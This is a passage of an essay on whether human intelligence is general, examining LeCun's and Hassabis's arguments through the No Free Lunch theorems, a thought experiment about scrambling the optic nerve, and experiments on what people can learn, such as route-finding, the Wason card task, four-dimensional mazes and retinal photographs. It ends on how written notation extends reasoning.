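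This is a good example of a possible blind spot, but it differs from the coin-toss functions. If the molecules follow a strong pattern, a fairly short program can describe it, even if no person would ever think of writing that program. A limit of a million bits therefore doesn't restrict the count to problems that people find natural. It excludes the coin-toss functions because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

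LeCun's reply still has some force. Most million-bit problems would read like a 20,000-word rulebook in which no rule is related to any other, and people would be very bad at applying one from memory. People also have blind spots. Yampolskiy mentions software that can predict whether somebody smokes from a photograph of the back of the eye, which people could not do. Cases like this are much better evidence for LeCun's view than the number of possible functions, because something other than a person can do the task.

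### No free lunch

LeCun and Hassabis both cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which also involves every possible function but is about learning. When averaged over all possible functions, with each counted equally, all learning methods are equally accurate on cases they haven't seen. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50%, the same as guessing. David Wolpert proved the first theorems of this kind in the 1990s, and similar theorems cover search, where the aim is to find the best of many options.

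Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of somebody who eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and finds it either tasty or not. Over three mornings, there are eight possible functions from mornings to answers. Suppose the eater knows the answers for Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday's. The last three columns of the table show how well three rules would predict it.

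| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Same as Tuesday | Opposite of Tuesday | Always tasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | tasty | tasty | right | wrong | right |
| tasty | tasty | nasty | wrong | right | wrong |
| tasty | nasty | tasty | wrong | right | right |
| tasty | nasty | nasty | right | wrong | wrong |
| nasty | tasty | tasty | right | wrong | right |
| nasty | tasty | nasty | wrong | right | wrong |
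| nasty | nasty | tasty | wrong | right | right |
| nasty | nasty | nasty | right | wrong | wrong |

All 16 possible rules, including these three, are right four times out of eight. Whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two rows fit, one with a tasty Wednesday and one with a nasty one, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

If the eater also has to guess on Monday and Tuesday, there are 128 possible methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one row, one in three rows, two in three rows and three in one row, so its average is still 50%.

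### What equal weights assume

The theorem is correct, but its result depends on giving the eight rows equal weight. After two tasty mornings, the chance of a third is still 50%. In a longer, equally weighted table, it would still be 50% after a thousand tasty mornings. Giving every function the same weight therefore amounts to assuming that experience is useless, so no method of learning from experience does well on that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has never justified the equal weighting.

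In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes giving all problems equal weight as a tool for comparing methods, not as a claim about the real world. A method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, so anyone who prefers one method has to assume something about those problems.

Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Over all possible functions, the second scientist wins as often as the first. Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine any scientist choosing the worst method, but says nobody has managed to state precisely what assumption about the world makes it a bad idea.

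Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker version of the theorem that needs no weights. For any method that learns only from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. One such situation is the contrary sequence, in which each digit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. This rules out a learner that is best in every situation, but one learner could still be better than another in every situation that matters. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which, for any learner, there is a second one that succeeds wherever the first does and in some other situations too. In these cases, one learner can be more general than another even though none is completely general.

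In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that, for search problems, the theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input gets which output, for any function in the set, always gives a function that is also in the set. Suppose a map is divided into squares, with a height written in each. Shuffling the heights of an ordinary landscape produces isolated spikes and pits, so the set of ordinary landscapes is not closed under permutation, and a walker looking for a summit can do better than chance by going uphill. Igel and Toussaint say that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation either.

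### Why the world is easier than it might be

As Chollet pointed out, many conceivable problems never come up in our universe, so the mixture we face is uneven. Wolpert fairly answers that an uneven mixture doesn't automatically favour any particular learner. If tasty and nasty mornings always alternated, for example, the best rule would be "opposite of Tuesday". So we also have to explain why the actual mixture suits the learners we have.

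Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick offer such an explanation for artificial neural networks. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels, each with one of 256 shades, can be any of 256^1,000,000 pictures. One might need a table with that many entries to say how likely each picture is to show a cat. Yet networks with only millions of adjustable numbers can recognise cats quite well. Lin and colleagues call this a "swindle", in which a network replaces 256^1,000,000 with something closer to 256 × 1,000,000.

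The swindle works because pictures of the real world are very unusual among all possible pictures. Physical things mostly affect their neighbours, so nearby dots tend to be related (locality). A cat is still a cat when it moves to the left, so the same test works everywhere in the picture (symmetry). The equations of physics usually combine only a few quantities at a time. Lin and colleagues argue that, because of such regularities, the data people care about and the data networks handle well are remarkably similar tiny fractions of what is possible. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, also emphasises locality, along with compositionality, which means that complicated things consist of simpler parts.

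If something similar is true of brains, then LeCun is right that people can perform only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but wrong to treat the size of that fraction as the problem, because what matters is whether it includes the functions people need. Physics alone can't guarantee that it does. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) argues that a function depends on the question asked about a picture as well as on the picture itself. It argues that questions about the physical world are probably not all local, and suggests instead that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution.

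For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether an ordinary black-and-white photograph has an even number of black dots. Changing any one dot changes the answer, so one has to check every dot. But a child with a pencil can find the answer by crossing off the black dots one at a time, so people can solve some problems that they can't solve by vision alone.

A learner designed for one kind of structure may also work where that structure is missing. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, including records of delayed flights, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed for vision. These networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and such patterns mean little in a table of flights. The networks still learned rules that worked on new cases. Goldblum and colleagues think this is because the networks tend to learn simple rules and most real data have simple patterns,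 whatever the subject. Yampolskiy suggests getting around the theorem by combining many methods in one machine, but the combination is itself a method, so the theorem still applies.

### Scrambling the optic nerve

LeCun's second argument about the optic nerve doesn't rely on astronomical numbers. He imagines cutting somebody's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects each fibre on one side to a randomly chosen fibre on the other. The connections never change, so the brain gets the same information as before, but in the wrong places. LeCun is sure the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the device were inserted in infancy.

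His reason is that nerve cells in the visual cortex, which first processes signals from the eyes, connect mainly to cells nearby. Normally, neighbouring points in the world send signals to neighbouring cells, so these connections are well suited to finding edges and shapes. After the scrambling, the two sides of an edge could end up at opposite ends of the visual cortex. Yampolskiy quotes this as an example of a task that no human could learn, but LeCun claims only that the person would not see as well.

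The scrambled nerve is a better argument than the number of functions because the task can be learned in principle. Recording where each fibre goes takes about 20 bits per fibre, or 20 million bits in total, which is tiny compared with the brain's capacity. The world beyond the device is also still full of patterns. If a brain can't learn to use them, the cause is its own wiring.

Nobody has done this to a person, but researchers have tried less drastic experiments. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. After eight days he could get about fairly easily, though researchers still disagree about whether the world ever comes to look upright to people who wear such lenses. In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, controlled by a television camera. Blind people who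 sat in the chair and moved the camera learned to recognise objects from the vibrations on their skin.

Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Some cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could also use this pathway to detect lights, though they saw less sharply with it than with a normal visual pathway.

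These experiments show that brains can adapt to seeing the world upside down, through the skin or with a different part of the cortex. But none of them tests a random permutation, because neighbouring points in the scene always stayed more or less together. Stratton's lenses turned the whole picture over without breaking it up, the camera sent neighbouring parts of the picture to neighbouring points on the back, and the ferrets' fibres kept roughly their usual order. So a brain that relies on locality could adapt to all three and still fail to adapt to LeCun's device.

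### Putting the picture back together

Computer programs can undo this kind of scrambling. Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, made thousands of pictures of overlapping discs, each 50 dots wide and 50 dots high, and shuffled the dots of every picture in the same random way. They then recovered the layout without using any record of how they had shuffled it:

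1. For each pair of dots, they measured how strongly the two colours were correlated across all the pictures. Neighbouring dots usually match, because most discs cover many dots at once.
2. They treated a strong correlation as a short distance.
3. A standard program called t-SNE then arranged the dots on a flat surface, putting strongly correlated dots close together.

Although there are more than three million pairs of dots, 157 pictures were enough to recover a layout whose distances had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ones. The program uses a few strong correlations to identify which dots are neighbours, and can reconstruct the rest of the layout from there. The layout that Rahman and Nemenman found with the discs also unscrambled photographs of faces, animals and landscapes. The method can't determine which way up the picture should be, or whether it is a mirror image, but Stratton's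 experience suggests that a person could adapt to that.

Efe and Ozakin (2026) solved a harder version in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*. They took pictures of handwritten digits, split each pixel's shade into bits, and shuffled all the bits together. Their program searched for a way to rearrange and combine the bits so that nearby values were related and the overall statistics stayed the same when the picture shifted. It recovered the digits, though possibly as mirror images. They also applied the method to recordings of nerve cells, given as lists of 110 firing rates with no information about what the animal was seeing. The program recovered the angle of the image in front of the animal, except that all its angles might be off by the same amount.

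Both programs assume that nearby dots are related. If the pictures were random noise, there would be no correlations from which to recover anything, so the programs don't escape the No Free Lunch theorem. But they assume less than the visual cortex does, because they don't assume in advance which fibres carry neighbouring dots.

An infant's brain might manage some of this too. While the visual system is developing, fibres whose signals are correlated tend to form connections close together, which helps to order the brain's map of the scene. But this process normally refines a map that is already roughly right, and it seems unlikely to be able to rebuild one from a completely random start, so LeCun is probably right about the visual cortex.

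The person would not necessarily be stuck. An engineer with scrambled optic nerves could still hear, talk and read Braille. With recordings of the scrambled signals, the engineer could use a program like Rahman and Nemenman's to work out which fibres belong together, and ask a surgeon to insert a second device that puts them back in order.

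## What people can and cannot learn to do

LeCun's scrambled nerve is a thought experiment, but researchers have also tested real people on tasks that seem outside the human range. An apparent failure may mean that people cannot learn the task, that they would need an impractical amount of time, or that they do it reasonably well but worse than a machine. Only the first would be a limit on what people can learn.

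Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI, which then fails to multiply 317 by 913. The company explains that most people can't do that either. With a pencil, though, most people who went to school can get 289,421 in a couple of minutes. Chollet gives the harder example of multiplying two ten-digit numbers, which takes 100 single-digit multiplications and seems impossible without paper. With extreme training, however, some people at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers and write down only the answer.

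To show that a task is out of reach, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information on it, then showing that even 120 years of learning would not be enough. But the estimate depends on the method, as it did when Turing's clerk had to find the card for adding one.

### Short routes and long ones

A salesperson who has to visit 20 towns and return home by the shortest route has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from. A computer that checked 1,000 a second would need 1.9 million years to check them all. People with a map are surprisingly good at finding short routes. *Global perceptual processing in problem solving* (Ormerod and Chronicle, 1999) describes a 1996 study in which James MacGregor and Ormerod asked people to draw routes through 10 or 20 points. The best human route for each problem was less than 0.3% longer than the best known route. Routes from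 a program that always went to the nearest unvisited point were 7.3% longer, and those from two better programs were just over 2% longer.

Those maps may have suited people unusually well. MacGregor and Ormerod made them by moving a few points inwards from a circle, so a good route looked like a dented circle. Ormerod and Chronicle showed 24 students various routes through the ten-point maps and asked how good a figure each one made. The students gave shorter routes better ratings. Perhaps people draw the neatest outline they can see, and it happens to be short. This would also explain their speed. According to *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, from 10 to 120.

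If people were using a general spatial intelligence, they should be just as good at finding the longest route as the shortest. *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) tested this in two experiments. For four towns at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, the shortest route follows the sides and is 4 km long, while the longest crosses the middle twice and is about 4.8 km long. With more towns, the longest route has many crossing lines. People were significantly worse at finding long routes than short ones. They even did worse at this than a program that always went to the farthest unvisited point.

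Chollet uses this result as evidence that human intelligence is specialised, and cites a review, MacGregor and Chu (2011), in *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman and Related Problems*. (In quoting Chollet, Yampolskiy credits it to the 1996 study, which was about short routes.)

The result is good evidence that human skill is uneven before any training, but weak evidence about what people can learn. Anyone can learn the farthest-point rule from one sentence, and with a ruler they would do exactly as well as the program.

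Practice helps, at least with short routes. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, let 28 people attempt 28 problems as many times as they liked and told them the length of each route. On average, first attempts were 3.9% longer than the best route and last attempts were 1.2% longer. People tended to keep the good parts of a route and change the bad ones, although they got worse at telling which were which after many attempts. It isn't clear whether they learned anything they could use on a new map, because the maps became harder as the experiment went on. Nobody seems to have given people similar practice with long routes.

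Some problems are too hard for any known device, so failing to solve them doesn't show that people are specialised. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues gave people tasks that varied in how hard it is to compute even a nearly perfect answer, and found that people did about as well as complexity theory predicts.

### Four cards

In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether a rule holds. The bar version has the same logical form, but each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other.

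| | Letters and numbers | In a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other | Anyone who drinks beer must be at least 19 |
| Cards | A, K, 4, 7 | beer, cola, 22, 16 |
| Turn over | A and 7 | beer and 16 |

Only about one person in ten solves the version with letters. Many choose A and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, because consonants can have even numbers too. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) gave both versions to 40 students in Florida, where the drinking age was then 19. None solved the letters version, while 29 solved the bar version.

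The psychologist Leda Cosmides (1989) argued that people have no general ability to check rules, but that evolution has given them a special mechanism for catching cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions, such as a 16-year-old with a beer. Students also did well with an invented rule that only men with a tattoo may eat cassava root, so familiarity alone could not explain her results.

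Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) had already proposed that people learn how permission works from everyday life. In one experiment they used a rule with almost no content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61% of people solved it, compared with 19% for a version with letters and numbers. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) then got good results with rules unrelated to permission by telling a story in which an exception would matter. Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) found support for Cosmides's view in a man with brain damage, who solved 70% of puzzles about safety precautions but only 39% of puzzles about exchanges. This suggests that the two kinds of reasoning use partly different mechanisms, though results from one patient can't show whether evolution or experience produced them.

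Teaching and discussion can both help people solve such puzzles. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) found that a semester of logic improved students' scores by only about three percentage points, but that a short lesson on how obligations work helped considerably more. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had students discuss the letters version in small groups. About three quarters of the groups solved it, compared with 9% of students working alone. This suggests that people who can't find the answer alone will often accept it once somebody explains it.

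### A maze with an extra direction

Chollet notes that people are excellent at navigating and fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and "effectively unable to handle" four. A four-dimensional space has an additional direction at right angles to length, width and height, so a position takes four numbers to specify. Nobody has ever lived in such a space, so it is a good test of whether people can learn something evolution did not prepare them for.

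Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano (2008) built a four-dimensional maze on a computer. Someone who walks three blocks north and two blocks east can point back to the start without seeing it. With practice, people learned to do the same accurately after following a winding corridor in the maze, which meant keeping track of how far they had gone in each of the four dimensions. Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain may have a set of general rules for handling spatial information rather than a built-in map of three-dimensional space.

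Michael Ambinder and colleagues (2009) gave people far less help, with little practice and no feedback. They used virtual reality to show people lines in four-dimensional space and asked them to judge the lines' lengths and the angles between them. People's judgements took the fourth dimension into account. Someone who noticed only three dimensions would judge a line that extends one metre in each of the four directions to be √3, or about 1.7, metres long, when its actual length is √4, or 2, metres.

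"Effectively unable" is therefore too strong. However, neither experiment involved fitting shapes together, and neither suggests that people will ever be as comfortable in four dimensions as in three. Chollet's claim that people learn most easily where their existing ways of seeing apply is better supported.

### Reading sex from the back of the eye

Yampolskiy lists several things that software can do but that he thinks no person could learn to do. Many depend on equipment. For example, eavesdropping through a light bulb requires an instrument that measures how the bulb vibrates when somebody speaks. Without that instrument, neither a person nor a computer would have the data.

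A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is a better test because doctors and software can look at the same picture. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could use such photographs to tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the correct order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For smoking, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* gives a much lower AUC of 0.71.

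*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Others have since confirmed that networks can do the task, though not always as well as the original. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported a network that was right about 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same collection as its training data, and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 with a varied group of patients.

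Eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. But medical schools had never taught them to look for differences, because nobody knew there were any. Some of the differences are ones that people can describe. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas look greener and bluer in photographs and have a more oval optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A simple statistical formula that combined such features reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults.

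Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) later taught people to see such differences. They studied what a network was responding to, made 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ, and confirmed five of them on new photographs. They then trained 26 eye doctors to look for the differences. The doctors at first did no better than chance, like people with no medical training, but improved a great deal.

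So people can learn this task, and Yampolskiy's argument needs a different example. People may never match the best networks, which probably also use features that nobody has identified. The experiment also shows how much people may depend on someone or something else to discover what is worth learning, since the eye doctors had looked at retinas for years without noticing the relevant features.

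### Losing at chess, and inventing it

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that computers beat Carlsen and that it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. If chess at that level takes only modest computing power and the best human still can't manage it, they argue, people must be badly suited to the game.

By the rough measure of chess ratings, learning has taken Magnus Carlsen further beyond a casual player than the best engines are beyond Carlsen. A player rated D points below an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, so a casual player rated 1,200 would need about 16,000 games to take one point from him. The best engines are rated about 3,600 on separate lists. The human and engine scales aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of about 700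 points would give Carlsen fewer than two points in 100 games.

People can also learn from chess engines. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and turned them into practice positions for four grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions that used the same ideas. Chess therefore supports LeCun if the question is whether people can perform any task well, but it is a poor example of something people can't learn.

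Hassabis replied that inventing chess is more remarkable than playing it perfectly. That is a fair comparison with engines, which only play the game they are given, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of human generality. No single person invented chess, which developed over centuries from an older Indian game. Narrow programs can also invent games. By 2012, Cameron Browne's program Ludi, which could only recombine the rules of existing games, had devised Yavalath, a board game that a publisher sold. Togelius (2012), in *Human intelligence is overrated*, says that computers could also invent games too complicated for people to play.

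Hassabis's stronger point is the variety of things people have invented, including jet aircraft. Chess is just one of them.

### Moravec's paradox

LeCun's side also appeals to Moravec's paradox, that computers find many things easy that people find hard, and the reverse. Yampolskiy quotes Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems are in the foothills, and moving about, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the mountain peaks. Advancing computers are like a flood that slowly rises. (It has since covered the foothills.)

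Moravec argues that people are strong in areas that long mattered for survival. Animals' sight and movement improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so walking feels easy even though it takes an enormous amount of computation. Arithmetic feels hard because people do it with brain circuits that evolved for something else. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people mistake their own specialised abilities for general intelligence.

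The paradox shows that how hard a task feels is a bad guide to how much computation it needs. It is less clear how general the pattern is, because the famous examples are the ones that surprised people. Unsurprising cases get less attention. For example, recognising whether a room is dark is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting the weather for a particular day next year is hard for both.

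Some things take people much more effort to learn than others. Children may need several years to learn long division and no lessons to recognise their grandmother, but they do learn long division. We would expect this uneven effort from a learner with a head start on some tasks, and a head start on walking doesn't prevent anyone from learning other things.

### Skills too new to have evolved

Togelius imagines putting a randomly chosen person in the cockpit of a landing jet, a semiconductor factory, the kitchen of a gourmet restaurant, or on a horse in Siberia. That person would probably know what to do in at most one of them. This is true, and it shows that nobody has all the skills that people collectively have. But the example only covers what someone can do without further training, and people can learn new skills, as every airline pilot had to learn to land a jet.

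Flying is good evidence of the breadth of human learning because our evolved senses can mislead a pilot. In cloud, without a visible horizon, the inner ear can't tell a steady turn from level flight. In 1954, researchers at the University of Illinois put 20 pilots with almost no instrument training into simulated cloud. All of them lost control, after 178 seconds on average. A short course on the instruments then taught them to ignore a sense they had relied on since infancy, and they nearly always managed to turn round and fly back out.

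Reading is also too recent to have evolved, since writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until a few generations ago. Yet the same small area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds to written words in readers of very different scripts. Dehaene proposes that learning to read reuses an area that already recognised objects and faces. Dehaene and colleagues (2010) compared 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. Learning to read had changed the area's responses even in those who learned late, and the area responded somewhat less to faces in better readers.

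Recycled brain circuits also keep traces of their earlier function. An animal needs to recognise a predator from either side, so the visual system treats mirror images as the same thing. Many children therefore confuse b with d at first, and have to unlearn this habit as they learn to read.

Advanced mathematics seems similar. Marie Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians while they judged statements from fields such as topology, and found activity in areas that also respond to simple numbers. Music is weaker evidence, because scientists disagree about whether humans evolved a capacity for it.

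These skills show that people can learn far more than evolution prepared them for, but the skills are not a random sample of tasks. People designed alphabets and cockpits for other people, and dropped the versions that were too hard to learn. A script whose letters people could not tell apart would never have caught on. The list of human skills leaves out tasks that people failed to learn, much as Yampolskiy's list leaves out tasks that software failed to learn. Flying and four-dimensional mazes are partial exceptions, because nobody could change how air behaves or how four-dimensional geometry works to suit the learner.

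### What separates people from other animals

Steven Piantadosi and Jessica Cantlon argue that people can handle much more information than other apes, and they reject "silver bullet" theories that credit one or two abilities, such as language or understanding other minds. For their 2024 paper, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, they reviewed earlier studies of simple tasks and found that people did better at virtually all of them, including memory for pictures, analogies, and keeping track of social relationships. If human intelligence were a bundle of specialised skills, one might expect the difference to lie mainly in one or two of them.

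They also argue mathematically that a small difference in memory can make a large difference in ability. For example, an animal that can remember a sequence of three calls, each of ten possible kinds, can tell 1,000 sequences apart, while one that can remember six calls can tell a million apart. Cantlon agrees with Darwin that people differ from other primates by degree, but believes that differences of degree in thinking become differences in kind.

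Some evidence suggests that young children's advantage over other apes is more a special social skill than a larger general capacity. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and tools. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. However, the children were only two and many of the apes were much older, so a general advantage may not have had time to appear.

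Practice seems to explain why a chimpanzee once outperformed university students on a memory task. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) flashed five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second, then covered them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu touched the covered numerals in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the students. Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students hadn't. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people similar practice, and they matched Ayumu.

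With practice, people can even learn some echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues count among the things people can't do well, though they remain far less skilled at it than bats. Liam Norman and colleagues (2021) taught 26 people, 12 of them blind, to click with their tongues and listen for the echoes. After 20 sessions over ten weeks, they could judge the size and orientation of objects and find their way through virtual mazes much better than before. On certain tests, some did as well as people who had echolocated for years.

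Greater memory capacity would help explain why people can learn so many kinds of task, since memory is useful for nearly all of them. It doesn't imply that people can learn anything. It also can't fully explain what people do now, because human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years before anyone wrote, played chess or flew a plane.

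## How writing and notation extend thought, and whose ability the result is

Writing greatly changed what people can do with their brains. It stores information, and it also lets people arrange symbols on paper so that they can see what to do next. A good arrangement can turn one hard problem into many easy ones.

### One multiplication, done twice

Yampolskiy's example, 317 × 913, is hard to do in the head mainly because there is so much to remember. Someone working without paper might multiply 317 by 3, add ten times 317, and then add 900 times 317. The table shows the most digits they would have to remember at once in each stage, leaving out zeros and assuming that they forget each digit as soon as they no longer need it.

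| Stage | Result | Most digits to hold at once |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the question | 317 and 913 | 6 |
| Multiply 317 by 3 | 951 | 8 |
| Add 3,170 | 4,121 | 8 |
| Multiply 317 by 9 | 2,853 | 9 |
| Add 285,300 | 289,421 | 8 |

The hardest moment comes just after the person works out that 9 × 7 is 63. They now have to keep the 3 and carry the 6, while still remembering the 31 left to multiply, the 9 to multiply it by, and the running total of 4,121. That makes nine digits, which is more than most people can repeat even when they have nothing else to do. The person also has to remember which digit belongs to which number while recalling multiplication tables.

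On paper, the same sum looks like this:

```
      317
    × 913
    -----
      951
     317
   2853
   ------
   289421
```

Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes nine single-digit multiplications and six columns of addition. At each step, the person looks at a digit or two, recalls a fact and writes down the result. For example, 9 × 1 is 9, and the 6 carried from the previous step makes 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. They never need to hold more than about three digits in mind: a two-digit product and a carried digit. Everything else is on the page, including their place in the calculation, which is marked by the next empty space.

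The method works because of place value, the rule that a digit's position determines its value. In 913, the 9 means nine hundreds, so one can multiply by 9 instead of 900 and write the answer two places further left. Someone who knows that 9 × 3 is 27 can therefore work out that 900 × 300 is 270,000. A child who knows the tables up to 9 × 9 can multiply numbers of any length, and longer numbers add steps without making any step harder.

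Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, analyze a similar multiplication, 965 × 273, done on paper. The person remembers the meanings of the digits, the multiplication tables and the procedure, while the page holds the shapes and positions of the digits, including how the rows line up. The person has to keep combining what they remember with what they see on the page.

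### Better and worse notations

If storage were the only benefit of paper, any readable notation would do. In Roman numerals without the subtraction rule, the sum is CCCXVII × DCCCCXIII. Multiplying every sign in one number by every sign in the other takes 63 small multiplications instead of nine, and leaves a heap of signs to sort and simplify. (The Romans sensibly did much of their arithmetic with counters on a board.)

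Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, compare number systems at four levels: how many dimensions a numeral has, what represents each dimension, the base, and the individual symbols. A tally has only one dimension, quantity. Most other systems have two, because they separate a power of ten, or of some other base, from how many of it there are. The number 317 illustrates the differences:

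| System | 317 | What shows how many | What shows the power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 317 strokes | Number of strokes | Nothing |
| Egyptian hieroglyphs | 3 coils, 1 arch, 7 strokes | Number of repeated signs | Shape of the sign |
| Greek letters | τιζ | The letter | The same letter |
| Arabic numerals | 317 | Shape of the digit | Position of the digit |

In Greek letters, 3 × 3 = 9 is γ × γ = θ, while 30 × 30 = 900 is λ × λ = ϡ. The letters don't show that these are nearly the same fact. In Arabic numerals, the same digits appear in both, and only their positions differ.

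Egyptian numerals have some advantages over Arabic ones. Seven is written as seven strokes, which a child can count, whereas the meaning of the sign 7 has to be learned. Addition is also easy to explain, because it only involves putting all the signs together and exchanging every ten of one kind for one of the next. But the repeated signs make numbers long, and multiplication needs a different method.

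### Oranges, doughnuts and coffee

The comparison of numerals is an analysis, not an experiment. For experimental evidence that the physical form of a problem matters, Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, used versions of a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. In each, the player has to rearrange three objects of different sizes among three places by following three rules:

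1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object from any place.

Eighteen students each solved three versions in random order, pretending to be waiters in an eccentric restaurant. With oranges on plates, they had to memorise all three rules. With rings, called doughnuts, on poles, they did not need to memorise the third rule, because nobody could take a ring from under another one. With full cups of coffee, they did not need to memorise the second rule either, because a small cup placed on a larger one would have spilled the coffee.

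The puzzle was easier when the objects enforced more of the rules. Students solved the coffee version significantly faster than the oranges version, in fewer moves and with fewer mistakes. Results for the doughnut version fell between the two, but did not differ significantly from those for the coffee version. Every mistake broke a memorised rule. Afterwards, few students could state the rules built into the objects, although they had followed them perfectly.

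Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons. People can check a physical rule by looking, which leaves more memory for planning. Players may also have taken the coffee as a hint to move the smallest object to its destination first, which is a good strategy. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with coffee, but in only 11 with oranges and 10 with doughnuts. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that the hint depended partly on culture, because players had to know that waiters shouldn't spill coffee.

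Two earlier experiments, each with 24 students, varied the number of rules. The hardest version, with three memorised rules, took up to ten times as long per necessary move as the version with one. A fourth memorised rule didn't make the puzzle significantly harder, perhaps because it left fewer moves to choose from. When all but one of the rules were physical, nobody made any mistakes.

A last experiment, with 36 students, used size, colour or position to represent the parts of the puzzle. Students were faster and more accurate with position. Arabic numerals also rely on position, though the experiment doesn't show that this is why they work well.

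These were small experiments with a short puzzle, so they give little evidence of how large the effect would be in engineering or law. They do show that an object can help without storing anything the player wrote down. Norman describes the coffee as making the same task easier for the player and the cups together, but as giving the player alone a different task with fewer rules to remember.

### Reasoning by looking and writing

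In 1986, David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton proposed that most formal reasoning works like doing a sum on paper. They modelled the mind as a network of simple units that settles on an interpretation of its input, much as people recognise a face. Such a network doesn't apply rules of logic, so they had to explain how people do logic and mathematics.

Their answer combined three abilities: recognising patterns, predicting the effects of actions, and changing the surroundings so that objects represent something. People are good at all three. In long multiplication, someone sees a 7 above a 3, recognises that the next thing to write is a 1, and writes it. This changes what is on the page, so the person then recognises a new next step. Each step needs only perception and a small movement, but together the steps give an answer that nobody could simply see.

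The same approach works for logic. Suppose all violins are instruments and no teapots are instruments. If you draw a circle for violins inside a larger circle for instruments, and a circle for teapots outside both, you can see that no violins are teapots.

People can also do such problems without a pencil. Rumelhart and colleagues thought people mostly do this by imagining the page, after first learning to use a real one. Mental abacus users fit this idea well. After long practice with a real abacus, they calculate by picturing the beads, and often move their fingers as if pushing them.

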